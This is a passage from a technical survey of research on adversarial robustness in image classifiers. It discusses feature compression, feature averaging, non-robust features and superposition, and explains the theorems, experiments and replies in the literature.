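The same group has since dropped the comparison with random noise. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out that almost every classifier, even the optimal one, withstands random changes better than deliberate ones, so they compare networks with the optimal classifier instead.

Their simplest theorem concerns $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions, with random Gaussian coordinates and a different label for each point. Any two points are then at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point tolerates perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 39 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. But a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right label and 0 for all the others can be fooled by a perturbation whose length stays constant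 as $d$ grows.

This happens because the score for one label must be zero on $d-1$ other points, so its weights must be at right angles to all of them. In $d$ dimensions, only one direction meets this condition. A data point of length $\sqrt{d}$ typically has a component of length about 1 in that direction, and the attacker only has to change that component. A related theorem covers $2^d$ data points with two labels.

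Gao and colleagues tested that second theorem on networks with 12 inputs. Of 50 training runs, 20 reached perfect training accuracy, and in 18 of those the weights also pointed close to the direction the theorem assumes. In these 18 runs, changing the network's answer took on average 36% of the perturbation the optimal classifier could tolerate, compared with a predicted 33%.

For general networks, they propose that this fraction is roughly the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the network's score changes fastest and the direction to the nearest input of another class. To check this on MNIST, they took five images of a 7 and erased part of the upper stroke in each until the network classified it as a 1. They then compared the smallest perturbation they could find with half the distance between the original and altered images. A prediction that tracked the cosine along the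 whole path from 7 to 1 was fairly close for four images (for example, 0.61 predicted and 0.69 measured) but far off for the fifth (0.35 predicted and 0.82 measured). The cosine at the original image alone was less than half the measured fraction for four of the five.

In a test on four ImageNet photographs of English springer spaniels, perturbations of 6% to 8% of half the distance to a photograph of an Afghan hound were enough to change the label. But the image halfway between two unrelated photographs is a double exposure, so half the distance is a poor guide to how much change a good classifier should tolerate.

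In 2019, "feature compression" meant reducing the input to a few numbers, but here it refers to an angle, which can be bad even in a network that discards nothing. For example, Gao and colleagues' own test network computes 3,000 linear hidden units from 12 inputs, so one can almost always recover the input exactly from the hidden layer. The network is still fragile because its final layer uses the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues agree that the fragility would disappear if the network used the direction that separates the classes. The title of a short abstract by the group, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, fits the evidence better.

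### A complete representation can still be fragile

An invertible encoder keeps all the information in its input, because the input can always be worked out from the output. A toy example shows how stretching can still ruin the encoder's robustness.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, (1, 0.01) for every cat and (−1, −0.01) for every dog. One encoder copies the input. Another copies the first number and multiplies the second by 1,000. Both are invertible. Gradient descent then trains a linear final layer on each representation, starting with weights of zero. It gives each entry of the representation a weight proportional to that entry's value for cats, because cats and dogs are exact opposites and every step therefore changes the weights in the same direction.

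With the copying encoder, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.01, so the score is proportional to

$$x_1 + 0.01\,x_2$$

and the attacker has to change a cat's $x_1$ by about 1 to flip the label. With the stretching encoder, a cat's representation is 1 and 10, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 10. The second entry is itself $1000\,x_2$, and the score becomes

$$x_1 + 10{,}000\,x_2$$

Now the attacker only has to lower $x_2$ by about 0.01. The two classifiers get the same information and make no mistakes on clean inputs, but one of them tolerates perturbations about 100 times as large.

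A better final layer would remove the fragility, since nothing is missing from the representation. But nothing in ordinary training favors that layer, because the fragile classifier already fits the data perfectly. More information therefore allows a classifier to be robust but doesn't guarantee that it will be. Researchers can test this on real images using networks designed to be invertible.

### When discarding information is optimal

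The opposite hypothesis also has a theorem. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study the prediction of a number $y$ from an input $x$ with $d$ dimensions, when only $k$ directions in the input matter. This is a multi-index model:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = g(Ux)$$

The matrix $U$ picks out the $k$ relevant directions, and $g$ can be any function of them. The quantity to minimise is the adversarial risk of a predictor $f$, its average squared error after the worst perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget:

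$$\mathrm{AR}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big(f(x+\delta) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

They assume that the input's components in all other directions are statistically independent of both $y$ and the relevant components. In a photograph of a cat, this would mean that the carpet carries no information about the animal or about anything else that helps identify it.

Under these conditions, for any predictor $f$ that uses the whole input, there is one that uses only the $k$ relevant components and has no higher adversarial risk. To construct it, average $f$'s predictions over all values of the irrelevant components, and call the result $h$. The proof has three steps:

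- Weaken the attack on $f$ by allowing changes only along the relevant directions, chosen without looking at the irrelevant components. This can only lower $f$'s risk.
- Against this weaker attack, $f$'s predictions still vary with the irrelevant components, and by independence their average is exactly $h$'s prediction. Squared error around an average equals the error of the average plus the spread, so $f$ does no better than $h$.
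- Even the full attack can't hurt $h$ more than the weaker one, because $h$ doesn't respond to the irrelevant directions at all.

Independence is essential. Suppose that $y$ equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an almost exact copy of $x_1$. The target depends on $x_1$ alone, but a predictor that discards $x_2$ is easier to attack than one that averages the two. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift a prediction based on $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$, but can shift the average by only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$, because the budget has to be split between the two inputs. Averaging $n$ such copies reduces the shift to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. Yi and colleagues have this kind of loss in mind when they argue that networks ignore informative features because other features make them redundant. But averaging gives no protection against an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$,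 who can shift every copy by $\varepsilon$.

The theorem also relies on the $\ell_2$ norm. Removing the part of a perturbation that lies in irrelevant directions always makes it shorter in $\ell_2$, so the restricted attacker is just as strong against $h$. In $\ell_\infty$, removing that part can increase the largest change to a single pixel and push the perturbation past the allowed size. Most standard image tests use $\ell_\infty$, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

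Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues derive a training recipe from their result, in which ordinary training finds the relevant directions and then only the final layer is trained adversarially. Once the network has the right directions, the number of examples it needs for the adversarial stage doesn't depend on $d$. They tested this in simulations with 100 input dimensions, one relevant direction and a network of 100 neurons. Networks whose first layer started in the right direction had considerably lower error under attack than networks that trained every layer adversarially from random weights.

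The theorem doesn't show which of the relevant features a robust classifier should use. Some of the $k$ directions may be easy to attack, and adversarial training of the final layer has to separate those from the rest. The theorem also doesn't justify reducing the $k$ directions any further.

### Why gradient descent merges features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that a simple network merges many useful features into a few, even when a much more robust solution is available.

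The data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes. One cluster might be sleeping tabbies and another black cats in long grass. The cluster centres all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are at right angles to one another. An input is one of the centres plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the input if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Half of the neurons count towards "cat" and the other half towards "dog". The network could use one neuron for each cluster. It could also use only two neurons, one whose weights are the sum of all the cat centres and one whose weights are the sum of all the dog centres. Each sum is proportional to an average, so Li and colleagues call the two-neuron solution feature averaging.

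With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ and 50 clusters in each class, each centre has length 100, and any two centres are about 141 apart. For an input at a centre, a classifier that picks the nearest centre tolerates a perturbation of about 71, half that distance.

For the averaging network, an input at a cat centre gives the cat neuron a sum of $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. The other 49 cat centres contribute nothing because they are at right angles to it, and the dog neuron's sum is zero. The attacker then moves the input slightly away from all 50 cat centres and slightly towards all 50 dog centres. A move of total length $\delta$ divides into 100 parts at right angles, each of length $\delta/10$, and each part changes one neuron's sum by $100 \times \delta/10 = 10\delta$. The cat neuron loses $500\delta$ and the dog neuron gains the same amount, so they are level when

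$$10{,}000 - 500\,\delta = 500\,\delta$$

which gives $\delta = 10$. The random noise in an ordinary input is about 100 long, and the network still classifies nearly all ordinary inputs correctly.

In general, the averaging network fails at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a network with a radius of order $\sqrt{d}$ exists. For these values of $d$ and $k$, the two radii are 10 and 100, up to constant factors. The example only illustrates the scaling, because the theorem assumes that $d$ grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which for 100 clusters would mean something like $10^{20}$ dimensions. Li and colleagues say that their assumptions may not be the tightest possible.

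Gradient descent reaches the averaging solution because all the clusters in a class change the weights of the same neurons. A cat neuron starts with tiny random weights and responds to a random subset of inputs. The first update adds a little of every cat input in that subset and subtracts a little of every dog input. This update is much larger than the starting weights, so from then on the neuron responds to all the cat clusters and none of the dog clusters. Each cat cluster then moves the weights towards its own centre. If the weights contain too little of one centre, that cluster's inputs have a higher loss and change the weights more until the amounts even out. The neuron therefore ends up with nearly equal amounts of every cat centre, and nothing in the training makes different neurons specialise in different clusters.

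A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Li and colleagues recount that Spencer Frei and colleagues had already shown that the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to fragile networks on similar data, even though these networks have near-perfect accuracy on unperturbed inputs and robust alternatives exist. Frei and colleagues' proof starts from a network that already classifies the training data correctly and concerns the limit of endless training, which networks may approach very slowly. Hancheng Min and René Vidal then conjectured in 2024 that the weights converge to averages of the cluster centres. Li and colleagues proved this for a finite number of training steps from small random weights, though with the network's second layer held fixed.

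### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues prove that, in this setting, giving each cluster its own label instead of one shared by its whole class prevents merging. They train a network to identify the cluster. Each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre, because training no longer pulls it toward the other clusters in its class. To classify an input as cat or dog, they add up the probabilities of all the cat clusters and subtract those of the dog clusters. This classifier has nearly perfect accuracy under all perturbations up to a radius of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is the largest possible up to a constant factor.

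Fine labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, but is still fragile at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Each neuron has its own cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in the class. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so the implicit bias that causes the problem with coarse labels helps with fine ones.

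Their experiments agree with the theory on artificial data with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. With two labels, each neuron's weights aligned about equally with all five cluster centres in its class, but with ten labels they aligned mainly with one. The same patterns appeared on CIFAR-10 when they split the ten classes into two groups of five and trained two new layers on top of an existing network. They took each original class's average representation as its centre.

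They also trained 18-layer image classifiers from scratch, with either two labels or ten, and scored both kinds on the two-way task. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five in CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy than those trained with two as the budget grew, both on these datasets and on the artificial data.

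These comparisons are well designed because they change only the labels, not the images or the task. However, testing with PGD alone can overstate robustness, particularly if training on ten labels changes the scale of the logits. Ten labels also clearly aren't enough to make an image classifier robust, since the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that scores zero on RobustBench learned from ten labels too. Merging might continue within each class, since "dog" covers many breeds and poses, but the experiments don't establish how much of the remaining fragility comes from that. Li and colleagues expect merging in real networks to be more complicated than a plain average, and they think it resembles superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

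Changing the training inputs is an alternative to changing the labels. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for a two-layer network and a different kind of structured data, that ordinary training produces a fragile solution, while adversarial training produces a robust one. A network can therefore learn the more robust features without anyone labelling them.

Separating features also takes a larger network, with one neuron per cluster instead of two in total. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a more general result about size, the "law of robustness". It applies to models that fit $n$ noisily labelled training examples, each with $d$ input values, so closely that their error is below the noise level. Given some conditions on the data and the weights, the output of such a model with $p$ adjustable weights must change somewhere at a rate of at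 least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$ per unit of input change. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes roughly $nd$ weights, while about $n$ are enough just to fit it. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $nd$ is about 150 million. The law gives a necessary condition, so a large network can still be fragile. It also depends on the number of weights and not on what a representation contains, so it isn't evidence for keeping more or less of the input.

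### Four encoders on the same data

The clusters that Li and colleagues study also satisfy the independence assumption of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, because the label depends on the input only through its components along the $k$ centres and the remaining directions contain independent noise. The table therefore compares different kinds of compression on the same example, with 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters. It gives the approximate length of perturbation that changes the label of an input at a cluster centre. The decision rule picks the nearest centre, except in the last row, where it picks the larger of the two sums.

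| What the encoder keeps | Numbers kept | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 10,000 | 71 |
| Components along the 100 centres | 100 | 71 |
| Components along 100 random directions | 100 | 7 |
| One sum for cats and one for dogs | 2 | 10 |

The figure for random directions applies to a typical pair of clusters and comes from the compression theorem, since $\sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.1$. All four classifiers get nearly every clean input right.

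Keeping the whole input gives no more protection here than keeping the 100 relevant components, so this example doesn't support the idea that a richer representation, meaning one that retains more of the input, is more robust. The compression theorem appears to support that idea only because random compression discards differences between the classes along with everything else. The two-number encoder is slightly more robust than the one that keeps 100 random directions.

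The example supports richness in the sense of more distinct features relevant to the task. Going from 2 features to 100 makes the classifier about seven times as hard to fool, if the final layer treats them separately. A final layer that adds up the cat features and subtracts the dog features would bring the figure back down to 10. The finer-label theorem adds some support for broader training, since more detailed labels led gradient descent to keep the features separate.

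Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues allow the relevant features to have almost any distribution and compare all possible predictors, but their optimality theorem identifies only the best predictor, which training may not find. Li and colleagues do prove what training finds, but only for two-layer networks and data whose centres are equally long and at right angles to each other. Photographs probably violate both sets of assumptions. For example, cats are more often indoors than horses are, so the background is not independent of the animal. An encoder that removed the background would take away something an attacker could exploit, but it would also lose some real evidence about the animal.

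## Controlled experiments on brittle and overlapping features

The theorems about clusters and codewords concern synthetic data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) examined whether real photographs also contain patterns that help both a classifier and its attacker. They edited photographs to build training sets that kept some patterns and removed others, trained ordinary networks on these sets, and tested the networks on normal images.

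### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget:

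$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the pixels that helped on clean images but hurt under attack were non-robust features. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because its loss depends only on how useful a feature is on clean inputs.

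Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two Gaussian classes. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first measurement gets 84% of inputs right, and an attacker has to move an average cat by 1 to change its label. Adding the second measurement raises accuracy to 98.7%. But the second measurement gets 40 times the weight of the first, so the attacker now has to move an average cat by only 0.125, an eighth as far.

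For this kind of data, adversarial training provably learns the right means but overestimates the variances, as if every measurement were noisier than it is. This mostly affects measurements with little real variance, so the classifier relies on them less. If photographs contain many such measurements, an encoder that keeps more predictive information will tend to keep more non-robust features too.

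### Removing the brittle patterns

To remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a robust network adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps until its representation in the robust network nearly matched that of the first image. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network uses therefore still predict the label, while other features come mostly from the randomly chosen image and are unrelated to the label.

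They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. All the figures below are for the normal CIFAR-10 test set, under $\ell_2$ attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
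| Ordinary, on images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Training on the robust images included no attacks, yet the resulting network classified almost half the attacked test images correctly at the smaller budget. The result held under PGD with up to 2,500 steps and under an attack with a different loss. It also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images.

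Ilyas and colleagues point out that the robust images contain less information about the original training set, so their result is evidence that discarding information can protect a network. The protection depended on which information the procedure removed, since the control images had also lost information and training on them gave no protection. The procedure used an adversarially trained network to determine what to remove.

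The new network was also much less robust than the one that had guided the editing. At the smaller budget, its accuracy was 77% on the edited images it had trained on, 62% on edited images it hadn't seen, and 48% on normal test photographs. So some of its robustness did not carry over to new images, and some depended on the editing.

### Learning from wrong labels

Another experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ distance, until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

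When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class in the list. The visible shape of a dog always appeared with the wrong label, so a network that learned from shapes would misclassify the test dogs. The new network still got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images right and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. When a robust network supplied the perturbations, the new network got 5.8% right and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. The perturbations that fool an ordinary network must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in normal photographs, and the new network relied on those patterns more than on the visible shapes.

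This also suggests why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network also fool another. If two networks learn the same brittle patterns, an attack that reverses those patterns will work on both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images and found that the ones that learned more were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

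### Replies to the experiments

A perturbation can shift even a robust feature slightly towards the new label. If the labels are random, nothing in the original image consistently counteracts this shift, so a network can learn from it. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect by training a linear model on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label images, the model classified 23.5% of normal test images correctly, so robust features probably explain some of the 63.3%. The shifted-label experiment is better evidence because the same test on its images gave only 6.8%, which is below chance.

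The definition of a non-robust feature is also rather loose. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh constructs one by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that their definition allows such features but argue that these can't explain their results. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the shifted labels would learn to misread the useful part and fail on normal images.

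Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He changed PGD to look for perturbations that fool one network but leave ten others correct:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the others, $t$ is the wrong class and $y$ is the right one. With a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But the images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network got only 2.5% of normal images right, compared with 23.7% when the perturbations came from PGD.

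Nakkiran also built a dataset without any brittle features. Its images are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. Removing every brittle feature from a representation would therefore not guarantee robustness, because a network can also become fragile by overfitting.

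Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's attack as support for their account of transfer, since a new network learned almost nothing from the images that didn't transfer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a later challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They followed the same editing procedure, then trained on the edited images with methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion. They scored each encoder with a linear probe and compared it with one trained the same way on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79% of its accuracy with the robust images but only 43% with the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200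 classes, supervised training on the non-robust images kept 65% of its accuracy and diffusion kept 14%.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. An encoder trained without labels might therefore learn fewer brittle patterns. But a supervised network determined which patterns went into the non-robust images, so it isn't surprising that they suited supervised training best. Networks trained in other ways may learn brittle patterns of their own.

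They also found that networks trained on the robust images had limited robustness to AutoAttack in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Ilyas and colleagues had trained and attacked their networks in $\ell_2$, so part of the drop may come from the change of norm. Even so, the 48% at the smaller budget does not establish general robustness.

### Features that share dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to the images. Another explanation is that a network can store good features in a way that makes them easy to disturb.

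In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that a single decoder of a given kind can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Two features can share one dimension if one increases its value and the other decreases it. When both are rarely active, a decoder with ReLU units recovers them almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

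Suppose a layer's output is a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

To read feature $j$, the next layer projects $h$ onto that feature's direction:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

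Suppose the "whiskers" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and only two of those are active in an ordinary photograph, each at strength 1. Together they add 0.2 of interference to the "whiskers" reading, which the network can remove by ignoring readings of 0.2 or less. An attacker who can change the strength of every feature by 0.1 shifts the "whiskers" reading by 0.1 directly and by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ through the others. The total shift is 0.6, six times what the attacker could achieve without the overlaps. The arithmetic is the same as in the cat-and-dog classifier, with features in place of pixels. But a real attacker changes pixels, and may not be able to move 50 features independently.

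### Evidence from a small network

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because the networks would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features.

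Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took this further. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The amount of superposition depends on how often features are active. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with one another, so the network can store more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions of the network, with each feature active in between 10% and 100% of inputs. They attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input, chosen to increase its reconstruction error.

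Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, with two features per dimension. With the attack of Elhage and colleagues instead, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

The experiment changes the data along with the superposition, so the correlation doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should bias the result in the opposite direction, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer active ReLU units to work through. Their adversarial training experiment avoids much of this problem because it compares networks trained on equally sparse data. Adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average overlap between features was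 about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

### Sparse autoencoders on a real network

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't count them directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct a layer's activations by adding up only a few of those directions at a time. Their dictionaries had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions.

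Gorton and Lewis applied the autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet either in the ordinary way or adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 or 5. For the same number of active directions (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that packs in more features should be harder to reconstruct from a few directions.

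The researchers say they can't think of another explanation, but adversarial training could also have made the activations vary along fewer directions. That would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less.

They also counted how many dictionary directions were active for each image. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for FGSM images and 351 for PGD images. In an earlier stage, PGD raised the average only from 73 to 101. We would expect this if strong attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also need more directions for any unusual input, adversarial or not.

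Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change the superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. Their ResNet-18 results show how robust training affects superposition, so they don't directly test the hypothesis that superposition affects robustness.

### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a classification task in which the right answer can be recalculated after an attack. The input has $k$ groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network multiplies the input by a matrix $W_e$ to get a representation $h$ with $m$ dimensions, then computes each class's score as $z_c = w_c^\top h$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ have to overlap, but the networks were still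 more than 95% accurate. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which group had the largest sum.

Their main proposition gives the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for raising the score of a wrong class $t$ relative to the score of the right class $s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between the two scores by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$$

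For a fixed length of $\delta$, this is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the vector it multiplies, so

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The attacker therefore changes each input number according to how closely its direction in the representation lines up with $w_t - w_s$. If the class directions overlap, the attacker also changes input numbers that belong to neither of the two classes.

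Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where each class's input enters the representation along that class's direction. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and the attacker wants to change the network's answer from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the best attack doesn't change its input. If class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the best attack changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41, so the largest change is to the input for class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. A perturbation of the same size also shifts the difference in scores about 1.4 times as far in the second arrangement. Both networks have two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

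PGD found perturbations that closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions would average about 0. But this is weak evidence that superposition is the cause. The formula is the gradient of a linear network, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should match whether or not the features overlap.

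In the comparison without compression, the network had as many dimensions as classes and learned directions at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on it and found no adversarial examples at any budget they tried. The only way to change the network's answer was to change which group had the largest sum. In another test, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

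### Why attacks transfer

Rotating every direction in a network's representation by the same amount leaves all the overlaps unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks that had arranged their features similarly. They controlled the arrangement by changing which inputs tended to be active together. Networks trained on independent inputs arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

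Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to brittle patterns that different networks learn from the same images. The images in this artificial task contain no such patterns, so similar overlaps between features can also cause transfer without them. Both explanations may hold for photographs, because networks that learn the same features from the same data could also arrange them in similar ways.

### More features or more dimensions

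Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes and the number of dimensions separately. The table gives robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

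Adding classes to a fixed number of dimensions made the network much easier to fool, while adding dimensions helped. With 8 classes in 2 dimensions, robust accuracy was 11.1%, but with 10 classes in 5 dimensions it was 87.2%. Overlap is probably not the only reason accuracy fell as classes were added. With more groups, the largest sum tends to be closer to the second largest, which would make the network easier to fool even without overlap.

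In these results, enriching a representation with more features makes it more vulnerable if its width stays the same, while giving the same features more dimensions makes it less vulnerable. In the proofs about feature averaging, a classifier was more robust when it separated 100 features instead of merging them into two, but its 10,000-dimensional space had room for all of them at right angles. Keeping more features may do harm if the network's representation has no room left for them at right angles.

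A wider representation wouldn't fix the problem that Ilyas and colleagues describe. If a pattern in the pixels is easy to reverse, an attacker can reverse it even when the network stores it in its own dimension. The artificial task has no such patterns, which is why widening the representation was enough to eliminate every adversarial example.

### Interference in image classifiers

To test their account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final scores. For each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they used the gradients at the pixels to estimate how much the perturbation raised or lowered each remaining class's score. They compared these estimates with how closely each class's direction in the bottleneck aligned with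 $w_t - w_s$.

With 2 bottleneck dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the score changes predicted from the overlaps and the actual changes under attack was 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted. The correlation fell to 0.59 with 5 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. This pattern is partly a result of the design, because with only two dimensions all ten scores depend on the same two numbers and can't move independently.

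Weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small, also reduces the number of dimensions a network uses, even without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional representations and counted how many directions carried 95% of the variance. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced this effective dimension from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation might unintentionally create adversarial vulnerability.

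However, the correlation describes which classes an attack affects. It does not measure how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues give robust accuracies for the bottleneck networks in an appendix, for PGD with a budget of 2/255:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
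| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

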